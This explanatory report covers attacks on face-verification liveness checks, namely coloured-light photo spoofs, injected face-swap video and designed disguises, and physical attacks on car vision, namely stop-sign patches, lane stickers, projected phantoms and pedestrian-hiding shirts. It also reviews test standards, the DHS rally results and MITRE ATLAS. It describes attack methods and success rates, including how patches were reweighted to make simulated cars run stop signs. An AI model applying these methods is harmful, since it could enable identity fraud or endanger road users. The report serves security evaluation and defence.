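Spectacle frames and patches take some skill to make. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvColor, an attack designed to be easy enough for an amateur. The attacker holds a printed photograph of the victim up to the camera and lights it with an ordinary coloured bulb. The system would normally recognise the print as a fake, but under certain colours of light it does not.

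The system in the study used an anti-spoofing model to check whether the face was real, a second program to check the picture's quality, and a third to match the face to an identity. The attack counted as successful only if the photograph passed all three stages. It got past the anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time and the whole system 88% of the time. If both rates come from the same trials, about nine in ten of the pictures that passed the anti-spoofing stage also passed the other two, which isn't surprising because the pictures show the victim.

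Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who learns only whether the anti-spoofing model accepted a picture. Their program searched for colours by trying different ones on a computer, without using gradients. The result is still an adversarial example, because they used the model to calculate the light, and it is also a presentation attack. A product that locked users out after a few failures would obstruct the search, but the colours they found worked repeatedly, so an attacker could search on one copy of a model and use the colours on other systems that contain it.

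It's harder to say how well the attack would work on a particular bank's app. Cao and colleagues single out a research model called CDCN++ as one of the most popular anti-spoofing models, and they leave out newer models designed for unfamiliar conditions. A supplier that trained its model on pictures taken under coloured light might stop the attack entirely. Someone applying for an account from home can control the lighting, as the suspect in Murcia did when he shone coloured bulbs on a forged card, but someone at an office door would have to bring a lamp, which a receptionist might notice.

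### Disguises made without calculation

People who want to avoid recognition in public rarely have a model to experiment on. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, asked professional designers what they would do in that position. The designers produced 120 ideas. The researchers made rough versions of 50 and tried them on in front of a camera, and 19 (38%) got past the software. This percentage is the share of tested ideas that worked, not how often any one disguise works.

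The team turned the successful ideas into seven disguises, three of them interactive, and asked 14 white participants to wear them past cameras in a corridor, in a hall and at a control gate. The software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so the main trial, with 39 participants of different ethnicities, used only the gate. The researchers compared three open-source models, three ways of measuring the distance between faces and four supporting programs, in up to 36 combinations.

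An open-source model can be a reasonable stand-in for a product built on it. Otherwise, the study is better evidence of which kinds of disguise can work than of how often they work. A commercial system may have a better model, a different threshold or a better-placed camera, and any of these could make a disguise fail. Petrelli and colleagues repeated their tests between spring 2021 and summer 2024 and found that the technology had improved, so a disguise that worked in the early trials might not work now.

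Any test of disguises also needs to measure how often the system misses people who aren't wearing one. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 police trial in London in which the system identified 89% of the people it was supposed to find, on a sunny day. If a hat reduced this to 60%, the system would miss 40 wearers in 100, but it would have missed 11 of them without the hat, so the hat would account for only 29. In a dim hall, where the software already does badly, almost any hat would seem to work if the test didn't include this comparison.

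The paper contrasts the 89% with the 19% from a 2018 police trial, in which eight of 42 matches were correct, and calls the change an impressive increase. But the two percentages appear to measure different things, so a system could score well on one and badly on the other. The 19% is the share of matches that were correct, while the 89% is the share of known people the system recognised.

Some of the findings contradict earlier papers in which masks, glasses and make-up worked well. Petrelli and colleagues attribute the difference to the patterns in the earlier studies, which researchers had calculated against a model. If they are right, ordinary glasses are a poor way to avoid recognition, and the 2016 frames worked because of their printed pattern.

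### Injected video and phone unlocking

The identity-checking company iProov tested an injection attack, and MITRE published the result as a case study in December 2025. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's red team collected pictures of its targets from public sources, swapped their faces into live video and fed the video to a financial services app in place of the phone's camera feed. The liveness check required movements, as the one in the Shanghai tax case presumably did, and it accepted the video. The team completed the identity check under a false name.

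iProov's attack required no deep changes to the phone's operating system, unlike the Android toolkit that Cybernews described, which an ordinary user couldn't install. An app that checks only for a heavily modified phone would probably have missed the attack.

The session was a simulation in a test environment. A live bank might also have checked the applicant's document, history and location. iProov sells defences against such attacks, so it benefits when a rival kind of check fails in public. The result is still credible, because criminals had already used injected video in Shanghai. But Mitchell doesn't give the number of attempts or name the app, so readers can't tell how often the attack would succeed or whether iProov's team chose an unusually weak target.

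Cao and colleagues mention researchers who got past Apple's Face ID with a modified pair of glasses, but phone unlocking is a separate problem, and a bank can infer little about its own app from such a result. A phone may have an infrared or depth camera, which can help distinguish a face from a flat picture, but an app that takes an ordinary selfie does not benefit from those sensors unless its developer uses them. An attacker also needs the victim's phone to get past its lock screen, whereas someone opening an account can use their own.

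| Test | Target | Attacker's access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacle frames, 2016 | Models recognising 10 and 143 people | Full knowledge of the model | At least 80% for avoiding recognition, with three wearers |
| MITRE's red team | Commercial face identification service | Customer account | Success, without a rate |
| AdvColor, 2024 | Three-stage face recognition system | Accept-or-reject answers | 88% overall |
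| Designers' disguises, 2026 | Three open-source models | None needed | 19 of 50 rough designs worked in the laboratory |
| iProov's red team, 2025 | Financial services app in a test environment | A phone with substituted camera video | Success, without a rate |

### How official tests count errors

Red teams and academics choose their own methods, so their results are difficult to compare. Official tests of liveness detection follow a common standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines two error rates:

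attack error rate = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

honest error rate = honest users rejected as attacks / all honest attempts

The standard calls these error rates the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Both depend on the threshold at which the software accepts a face as real. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) notes that lowering one rate raises the other, so it reports the APCER at a threshold meant to reject 1% of honest users. As with phishing detectors, neither rate is very informative alone.

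In an invented example, a laboratory shows a product 300 fakes and 300 honest users, then repeats the test with a stricter threshold.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs accepted, of 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Screens accepted, of 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Masks accepted, of 100 | 30 | 12 |
| Honest users rejected, of 300 | 6 (2%) | 24 (8%) |

At the lenient threshold, the product accepts 33 of 300 fakes, or 11%. But an attacker who knows about the masks will use one, and 30% of masks pass. If the laboratory had shown the product 1,000 photographs instead of 100, the overall rate would have fallen to 3.5% even though the product was no better. Testers should therefore report the rate for the most successful type of attack. *Face Presentation Attack Detection in Learned Color-liked Space* (2018) makes a similar point about the standard's attack error rate, which accounts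 for an attacker's expertise, resources and motivation in the worst case.

The best threshold for a bank depends on how many of its applicants are attackers. If 500 of 100,000 applicants wear masks, the lenient threshold lets in 150 attackers and rejects 1,990 honest applicants, while the strict one lets in 60 attackers and rejects 7,960 honest applicants. The strict threshold stops 90 more frauds but rejects 5,970 more honest applicants, or about 66 for each additional fraud stopped. If a fraud costs $5,000, as in the earlier examples, the strict threshold saves money only if losing an honest applicant costs the bank less than about $75.

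Researchers often average the two rates. In the example, the average is 16% for the lenient threshold and 10% for the strict one, so the strict threshold looks better. This average gives attacks and honest attempts equal weight, although the bank has 199 honest applicants for every attacker.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test to the ISO standard with 150 fake samples, 50 genuine ones and six people. If a product accepted none of the 150 fakes, its maker could truthfully advertise an attack error rate of 0%. But a product that really accepts 2% of such fakes would reject all 150 about one time in 20. The results for genuine users are even less reliable, since 50 samples from so few people can't represent a bank's customers.

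ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks, while a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks. A product can pass a test for one kind of attack and fail a test for the other. A laboratory testing for injection has to try different routes into the software, such as virtual cameras, programs that imitate a phone, and interference with messages between the app and the server.

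### The Homeland Security rally

The US Department of Homeland Security tests products from many companies under the same conditions. Its Science and Technology Directorate ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025. The rally had separate tracks for matching selfies to documents, checking documents and detecting presentation attacks. The presentation attack track used high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks and other techniques, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*.

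That track had 18 systems. Six were active, asking the user to do something such as blink or turn their head. The other 12 were passive, judging a picture or video without asking for any action. The department set a minimum standard and a more demanding goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met at least the minimum for honest users, but only one met it for attacks. Three of the active systems also met it for attacks, and the other 14 systems accepted too many attacks.

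Suppliers may have tuned passive systems for convenience, since customers complain about being rejected but not about fraud that hasn't been discovered. Another possible explanation is that a still picture contains too little information to recognise a good mask, but the one passive system that met the minimum suggests otherwise.

The department replaced the companies' names with codes, and some companies then identified themselves.

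| Company | Type | Attack error rate | Honest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Identy.io's system stopped every attack, the best result of the 18 systems, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But it missed the 5% minimum for honest users. Idemia's active system took 23 seconds on average, while Paravision's software took 2.3 seconds to run.

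Companies with good results are the most likely to identify themselves, so a buyer who reads only their announcements will get far too favourable an impression. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports the department's finding that the median system detected 53% of presentations of the most successful kind of fake. It therefore accepted 47%, compared with the 7% limit that NIST recommends for false presentations. The comparison is rough, because the liveness track didn't test whether the face matched the victim, and a mask can look alive without looking like anyone in particular. However, a good printed photograph or video of the victim would usually match.

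Results look much better in the matching track, where the department's figures show that the systems detected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts. That is one false match in 10,000, and the rules for the rally's second round ask suppliers for a threshold that corresponds to the same rate. If the first round did the same, the figure mostly confirms that the suppliers set their thresholds correctly. The share of honest users who still matched at that setting is more informative, and its median was 99%. However, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that only ten of the 16 systems met every minimum and only five met every goal.

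Document checks did worse, which matters because Jaklitsch and the Hong Kong groups relied on forged documents. The median system detected 87% of fraudulent documents and accepted 79% of genuine ones. One of the seven systems rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones.

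An honest applicant has to pass all three checks. With the median results, and assuming that failures are independent, the chance is

0.99 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.75

which agrees with the department's statement that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the whole process. Most of them failed at the document check. A company that bought a better face matcher would barely reduce the number.

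### The same products in poor light

How often a system rejects honest users also depends on where they take their selfies. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine passive systems from different companies, all but one of which were already in use by 2024. In September of that year, 634 paid volunteers had their pictures taken on three models of smartphone, some in office light, some in near darkness, and some with an app that took the picture automatically. The suppliers had set their systems to reject 1% of honest users.

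When a member of staff guided the volunteers in office light, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone. Four systems did so with the automatic app, and only one did in near darkness. The automatic condition is closer to what a bank's customer does at home, but its light was also warmer, so the app may not explain the whole difference.

One system rejected no volunteers in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of those using an iPhone 14, 38% of those using a Google Pixel 7 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. A laboratory that tested it only on the Samsung would have found a minor weakness, even though the system would have been a serious problem for a bank whose customers mostly own iPhones. Another system rejected 44% of Samsung users even in office light, 44 times the rate its supplier intended.

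Howard and colleagues didn't present any fakes, so they didn't directly test security, but their results could still affect it. If a bank finds that its software turns away two-thirds of the customers in some group every evening, the bank may lower the threshold or let them skip the check. Either change would help an attacker, and the product's certificate would still list the attack error rate at the old setting.

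Fakes might also be harder to recognise in poor light, which hides the edge of a mask or the texture of paper. Testing this would require showing the same fakes to the same systems in good and poor light.

### The extension to deepfakes

The 2025 liveness track covered things shown to a camera. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department is adding tests for deepfakes and AI-generated documents in a second round, which it announced in September 2026. Companies can apply for the liveness and deepfake tracks from December, and testing will continue into 2027, so there are no results yet.

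In the deepfake track, each company that enters a detector will contribute 1,000 fake images, which should be ones that its own software catches but other companies' software might miss. The department is also asking other organisations for examples. It wants to know whether a detector that recognises deepfakes made with one method also recognises those made with others.

This arrangement should produce a varied and difficult collection cheaply, but a company can't contribute a fake that its own software misses. If a new method fooled every detector in the test, the companies' images would include no examples of it, and the results could still look excellent. Images from outside organisations are therefore the more important part of the collection.

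Defending against injection involves both recognising fake images and detecting video that doesn't come from the phone's camera. The second check might have stopped iProov's attack even if the video was flawless. The published plan for the track describes detectors, collections of deepfakes and methods of making them. These test whether a product can recognise a fake image. A test like CEN/TS 18099 is needed to check whether it can also detect a substituted camera.

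The department plans about two rounds of the rally a year and will keep updating the fakes in the liveness track, which makes it harder for a supplier to train its software on last year's test. The selfie-matching track will include pictures taken in low light. Companies will stay anonymous by default in the second round, but the department expects to publish their names from the third round. Until then, Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether they took part and which code was theirs.

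### What a certificate leaves untested

Suppliers often advertise certificates from private laboratories. FaceTec (2025), which sells face checks, lists several for its own product. BixeLab found that the software accepted no presentation attacks and rejected all 48 injection attacks. Ingenium tried more than 40 types of injection attack, and the software detected all of them. FaceTec compares Ingenium's test to the high level of CEN/TS 18099.

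These are good results from outside laboratories, although FaceTec chose which to list. But a product that let through 6% of injection attacks would still stop 48 in a row about one time in 20. The 48 attacks were also probably not a random sample of what criminals do. They used methods the testers already knew, and no number of tests of known methods can measure how likely a new one is to succeed.

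The certificates also apply to particular versions. Ingenium tested version 9.7.92 of the Android software, and a bank might use an older version or the iPhone one. A supplier's results can differ even between official tests. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports Idemia's statement that its software caught every fake in the department's 2024 test. The Idemia system in the 2025 rally let 3.3% of fakes through. The fakes may have been better in 2025, or the company may have entered a different product, but a bank relying on the 2024 result would have expected the software to catch every fake.

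Similarly, a successful attack proves only that the attack is possible on the version tested, under the testers' conditions, not that criminals use the method or would make money from it. The Shanghai case is better evidence than any of these exercises that criminals use injected video, because investigators found people doing it.

Neither kind of test covers the rest of the bank's process. The bank chooses how many times an applicant can retry, what happens when the app crashes, and whether customer service can approve someone the software rejected. A bank can learn more by paying testers to attack its own app with the settings it uses, and it would need to repeat the test after each major update.

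## Tests of driver assistance and self-driving systems

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it dozens of times, whereas a bank's face check may decide from a single selfie. An attack on the car has to work at the right moment to affect the driving. Most published studies of attacks on cars' vision measure how often a model misreads individual pictures. Fewer measure what the car does next, and their results often differ from those for individual pictures.

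Driver assistance systems help a driver who remains responsible for the car, for instance by displaying the speed limit or steering within a lane. Self-driving systems operate without such a driver, at least on some roads.

### From a missed frame to a missed sign

A car's camera delivers perhaps 20 frames a second. A model called the detector marks and labels the objects it recognises in each frame. A tracker links these detections over time, so that the software treats repeated detections of a sign as one sign getting closer. The planner chooses a response, such as stopping at the line, and the controller carries it out by braking and steering. The next frames show the road from the car's new position, and the process repeats.

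Trackers ignore brief errors because detectors make many of them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several trackers. The one in Autoware.AI, an open-source self-driving program, starts following an object after three consecutive detections and drops it after five consecutive misses. Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving software, uses four detections and six misses, and one research tracker drops an object only after 40 misses.

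Suppose a patch stuck to a stop sign hides it from the detector in 70% of frames, and the tracker drops an object after five misses in a row. The chance that any given five frames are all misses is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. But the car takes many frames, so the patch gets many chances. If misses fell at random, the first run of five would come after about 17 frames on average, which is less than a second of driving. Against the tracker that waits for 40 misses, the average wait would be about three days.

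These calculations treat the frames as independent, but neighbouring frames show almost the same view. A patch that works in one frame will therefore probably work in the next, and may then stop working altogether as the car gets closer. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes on a computer to test where a fixed patch works. Patches that succeeded from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. The usual shortcut of pasting a patch into photographs was most misleading for close views from the side, such as a car's view of a roadside sign just before passing it. For these views, it could predict frequent success for a printed patch that almost never worked.

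The distance at which the misses occur therefore matters. A car that needs 20 metres to stop can stop detecting a sign at 40 metres, detect it again at 25 and still brake in time. Missing the sign only in the last ten metres doesn't prevent the stop either, because the car is already braking.

### The demonstrations of 2019 and 2020

The tests that made the subject widely known used real cars. In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, on Tesla's driver assistance system. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV (2019), stickers on the road made the car enter the lane for oncoming traffic. Cyware's *Security experts fool a Tesla car into driving on wrong lanes* identifies the car as a Model S 75 with Enhanced Autopilot.

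The laboratory also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, using access to the car's software rather than deceiving a camera. Tesla said that security updates had fixed the weakness that allowed this. The South China Morning Post reported that Tesla called the stickers "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to.

That reply assumes the driver has enough time. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated patches that look like dirt on the road. These are harder to calculate than patches for a sign because moving the car changes what the camera sees next. The pattern has to keep working from each new position the attack puts the car in. In preliminary results, a state-of-the-art lane-keeping system crossed the lane boundary in as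 little as 1.3 seconds. At 60 mph, a car travels about 35 metres in that time. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) develops the attack against lane centring, which steers continuously to keep a car in the middle of its lane.

Other researchers altered speed limit signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial system of this kind, achieved without access to the model. In a better-known test, reported in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (February 2020), the security company McAfee put a small sticker on a 35 mph sign. Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system read the sign as 85 mph, and a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X both sped up, according to MIT Technology Review.

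MIT Technology Review wrote that a passing driver would almost never notice the alteration. Mobileye disputed the test's significance, objecting that a person could have misread the sign too, according to Business Insider. If Mobileye is right, the case would resemble a forged licence more than an image that only a machine misreads.

McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Neither company planned to fix it on existing cars, though Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera system could handle such signs. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* supports this, reporting that McAfee's method failed on newer versions of both cars.

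The trick also worked only with a particular sequence of events around switching on the assistance function, according to Fortune (2020). Steve Povolny of McAfee told the magazine that nobody was likely to use it maliciously "until we have truly autonomous vehicles". His judgement, like Tesla's reply, relied partly on there being an attentive driver, which a driverless taxi does not have. His point about motive is harder to dismiss, because a stranger earns nothing when somebody else's car speeds up, and a person who wants to cause a crash could take down a stop sign, which would also deceive human drivers.

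Researchers also began studying projected images, or phantoms, in 2020. A person with a projector can make a false object appear and vanish without leaving anything on the road. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) notes that such projections work only at night, and proposes road paintings that look like a solid object from the height and distance of a car's camera. In a driving simulator, the paintings deceived detectors in over 90% of cases under the best conditions.

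The paintings start to affect the detector within about ten metres, which Shuvo and Hossain see as a danger because the car has no time for a safe manoeuvre. But the short distance can also protect the car. They calculate a window of 0.18 seconds at 50 mph, in which a camera running at 20 frames a second would take three or four pictures. A tracker that needs four detections in a row might not react before the car had driven over the painting. They measured success by the detector's output, so their success rate does not show how often a car would brake.

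### A simulated car that stopped anyway

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs with patches from three earlier attacks and filmed them from the path a car would take, starting 45 metres away. They ran four detectors on the footage to measure how often each found the sign at each distance. They then used these rates in a driving simulator, where a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controls approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

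The most successful attack hid the sign from its target detector 71.2% of the time. But the car stopped for every patched sign in the settings where it stopped for an ordinary one.

The detection rates behind the 71.2% help to explain this. The detector was YOLO v2.

| Distance from the sign | Ordinary sign detected | Patched sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
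| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The success rate averages the detector's misses over nine stretches of road, and in five of them the detector couldn't find an ordinary sign either. By the same average, the detector missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the patch added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The patch helped the attacker only in the last ten metres, which is about the distance a car braking hard from 25 mph needs to stop.

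The other three detectors found the signs from farther away, but the patches still failed at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker never lost it.

The car's immunity also depended on its brakes. The distance needed to stop from speed v at a steady deceleration a is

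d = v² / 2a

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and about 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4 m/s², which is gentler on passengers. A patch designed against YOLO v5 hid the stop sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres, but in only 12% between 20 and 25 metres. The car that braked hard therefore always detected the sign in time to stop. The car that braked gently ran the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole car therefore doesn't hold for every reasonable design.

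The researchers then redesigned the attacks. Attack designers usually make a patch work at many distances by testing it at many sizes, and earlier designers had given every size equal weight. But a sign's size in the picture is proportional to one divided by its distance, so it grows slowly at first and then very quickly as the car approaches. If a sign is 50 pixels wide at 30 metres, it is 100 at 15 metres and 300 at 5 metres. A car driving steadily from 30 metres to 5 spends 60% of that time with the sign between 50 and 100 pixels wide, but a designer who weights all sizes equally devotes only 20% of the tests to that range. The other 80% use close views, where the car is already braking or is too close to stop.

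Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by how often a camera would see them and left out distances too short for the car to stop. With both changes, the car failed to stop in an average of about 70% of runs, up from zero. At 35 mph with YOLO v5, the car ran the sign every time. At 25 mph it did so in only one run in ten, even after a further adjustment, because a slower car can detect the sign late and still stop.

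They also tested a printed T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian. The original attack already worked on the whole car, which hit the pedestrian in 47% of the simulated runs. The redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. A low success rate for attacks on stop signs is therefore no evidence that a car will recognise a pedestrian wearing such a shirt.

In all these simulations, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, which somebody trying to deceive a car on sale usually lacks.

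### Four cars on the roof of a car park

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same group in Irvine, tested patches on commercial cars whose detectors they couldn't inspect. They borrowed or rented four of these five models, all from 2023 or 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They kept the fifth on the list so that readers couldn't tell which results belonged to which maker.

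The researchers drove each car at 5 mph towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of an empty car park. They used three published attacks to generate the patches, and calculated each patch on two public models as substitutes for the cars' own. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. The attack failed on all three runs in 28 of them and succeeded on all three in the other two. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and the researchers informed its maker. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for their patches on other research models.

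Three runs are too few to rule out a particular attack on a particular car, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The overall rate is more reliable. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But the estimate counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumes that one model represents its maker's whole range.

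The researchers suspected that cars store signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

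Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f be the chance that the attack works in one stretch. If the stretches are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f^m

chance of making the car accept a false one = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f at 70% and five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 17% of the time, because the attack has to succeed in every stretch, but gets a false sign accepted 99.8% of the time, because one success is enough.

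Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to recalculate older results. One attack had hidden a stop sign in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success rate over the whole approach to the sign was 6.6%. Another attack's rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. These estimates assume that the attacker knows the model. For an attacker who doesn't, the second attack had an estimated 12.4% chance of hiding a sign, while a related attack from the same original paper had a 64.2% chance of making a false sign appear.

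The same reasoning suggests that the rooftop test was unusually hard for the attacker. If a car can read a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it, the approach lasts about 13 seconds at 5 mph but only two at 35 mph. An attack that works in 90% of one-second periods would then hide the sign throughout the approach 24% of the time on the roof and 82% of the time on a road. The researchers drove slowly because of the car park's speed limit, so the cars might do worse in traffic.

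Sign memory can't explain all the results, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that the two patches deceived had it. Differences between the cars' detectors, which the makers keep secret, probably mattered too.

The researchers didn't try false signs on the four cars, but their memory test implies that a car could memorise an ordinary printed copy of a stop sign, with no calculated pattern, if somebody held it up for a second. A projected sign might not have to last much longer. All four cars also displayed the unaltered signs on the roof, where no map would show a stop sign or a speed limit. Mobileye told reporters in 2020 that self-driving cars would support their cameras with maps, but a map doesn't seem to have stopped these cars from accepting a misplaced sign.

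The harm a false sign could do depends on how the car uses it. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard may only confuse the driver, but the 2016 Teslas in McAfee's test used it to set their speed. The rooftop study measured only what the four cars displayed, so it doesn't establish whether any of them would have braked.

### Small robots that steer by camera

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) deceived the cameras used to steer two real but very small machines, the low-cost JetRacer and Yahboom X3 research robots. A neural network predicts a point on the road from the lower half of each camera image, and the software steers towards that point.

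The team ran ten trials of each attack. In each trial, the car drove normally for five seconds and then under attack for eight, and the team measured how far the steering command moved from its normal average.

| Attack | Average change in steering | Increase in processing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | — |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.274 | None |
| Gradient-based attack, one step | 0.272 | 24% |
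| Gradient-based attack, ten steps | 0.419 | 3,360% |
| Synthetic road picture in place of the camera's | 0.342 | 9% |
| Direct change to the steering command | 0.723 | 2% |

The projected lines changed the steering about 15 times as much as normal variation did. They are the only attack in the table that an attacker could carry out from outside the robot. For the others, Nguyen and colleagues assumed the attacker had already broken into its software. That attacker has little reason to calculate an adversarial example, because changing the steering command directly had a larger average effect and required almost no computing. That average is uncertain, however, because the effect of the direct change varied greatly from trial to trial.

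The gradient-based attacks also made large changes to the image. Each change could be as large as about 57 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, compared with four in the earlier picture of the robin. The ten-step version also slowed the robot's computer so much that it processed about two-thirds fewer frames, and that delay may have caused some of the change in steering.

The robots resemble road vehicles in that their steering changes what the camera sees next, so an error can grow or correct itself, as it can for a car that drives over one of Sato's road patches. But they differ from road vehicles more than they resemble them. The robots travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second, at most about 4.5 mph, under controlled light on a clearly marked track. They had one camera, no second kind of sensor to check it against, and no defences. The network turned each picture into a steering command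 without a tracker, so a single misread frame could move the wheels. All the figures in the table come from the Yahboom, whose special wheels let it move sideways, unlike an ordinary car.

Nguyen and colleagues also didn't record the robot's true path, how often it left its lane or whether it hit anything. An average change in steering counts left and right swings equally, although they may cancel out. The ten-step attack often made the steering swing rapidly from side to side, so it could have moved the robot less far off course than the projected lines did, despite its higher score.

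## Incident databases and vendors' attack statistics

Police files, research collections and product tests each cover a small part of the problem. Several organisations have tried to gather cases from everywhere into public databases, and companies that sell fraud detection publish totals of the attacks they have caught. These figures depend heavily on what people notice and choose to report, so they don't reliably show how common attacks are.

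### How a case gets into ATLAS

MITRE started ATLAS, its collection of attacks on AI systems, in 2020. The project's early *Case Studies Page* listed 11 cases and set three conditions for new ones. The attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine learning system, the target had to be a commercial system in production, and contributors needed permission to share the information unless they had already published it. The organisers wanted a range of attackers, techniques and uses. A catalogue built for variety needs only one or two examples of each kind of attack, so its proportions can't be used to estimate how often each kind happens.

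MITRE says anyone can submit an incident through a public website. In practice, much of the material comes from security companies and researchers. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 companies, five of them banks, for their help with a recent expansion. Contributors can gain publicity. When MITRE accepted a case from the security company Trend Micro, the company announced that only 31 cases had been accepted since 2020 and called its contribution "both rare and highly impactful".

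MITRE labels each case in *ATLAS* (2026) as either an incident or an exercise. In the July 2026 release, 18 of the 68 cases are incidents and 50 are exercises. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks, but it is stricter about what it adds to ATT&CK. MITRE says it does not add techniques that have only been used in red team exercises. Applying that rule to the ATLAS cases would remove about three-quarters of them. Including exercises gives defenders earlier warning of new methods, but it means the total can't be used as a count of crimes.

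### The ten cases that involve vision

MITRE doesn't mark which cases involve computer vision, so counting them takes some judgement. The July 2026 release has ten if the count includes every case where the target analyses images or where somebody obtained such a system's model or code. Five are incidents and five are exercises. An eleventh case, about poisoning large datasets collected from the web, could also count because developers may train vision models on such data.

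| Case | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform | Incident | Fraudsters passed a face check with injected video |
| Clearview AI | Incident | A researcher got into private code and storage |
| ID.me | Incident | A man passed identity checks with forged licences |
| Commercial phishing detector | Incident | Altered logos evaded one model, but other components flagged the pages |
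| ProKYC | Incident | A security company found a tool for sale |
| New Microsoft product | Exercise | Altered images made a model give wrong answers |
| Face identification service | Exercise | A physical pattern produced a chosen wrong answer |
| Android apps | Exercise | Researchers found 54 apps open to a backdoor attack |
| Mobile face check | Exercise | iProov's team passed it with a face swap |
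| Google Photos | Exercise | Researchers extracted models from the app |

The five incidents are very different. One involves ProKYC, a program that makes false identity documents and matching selfie videos. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found it on sale to criminals, and MITRE describes how a buyer could use it. MITRE's entry doesn't identify any account opened with it.

The phishing case comes from research by Apruzzese and colleagues. MITRE calls the altered logos adversarial examples, although the phishers changed them by hand. The logos got past the model that looks for imitated brands, but the detector combines several image classifiers, and the others still flagged the pages as phishing.

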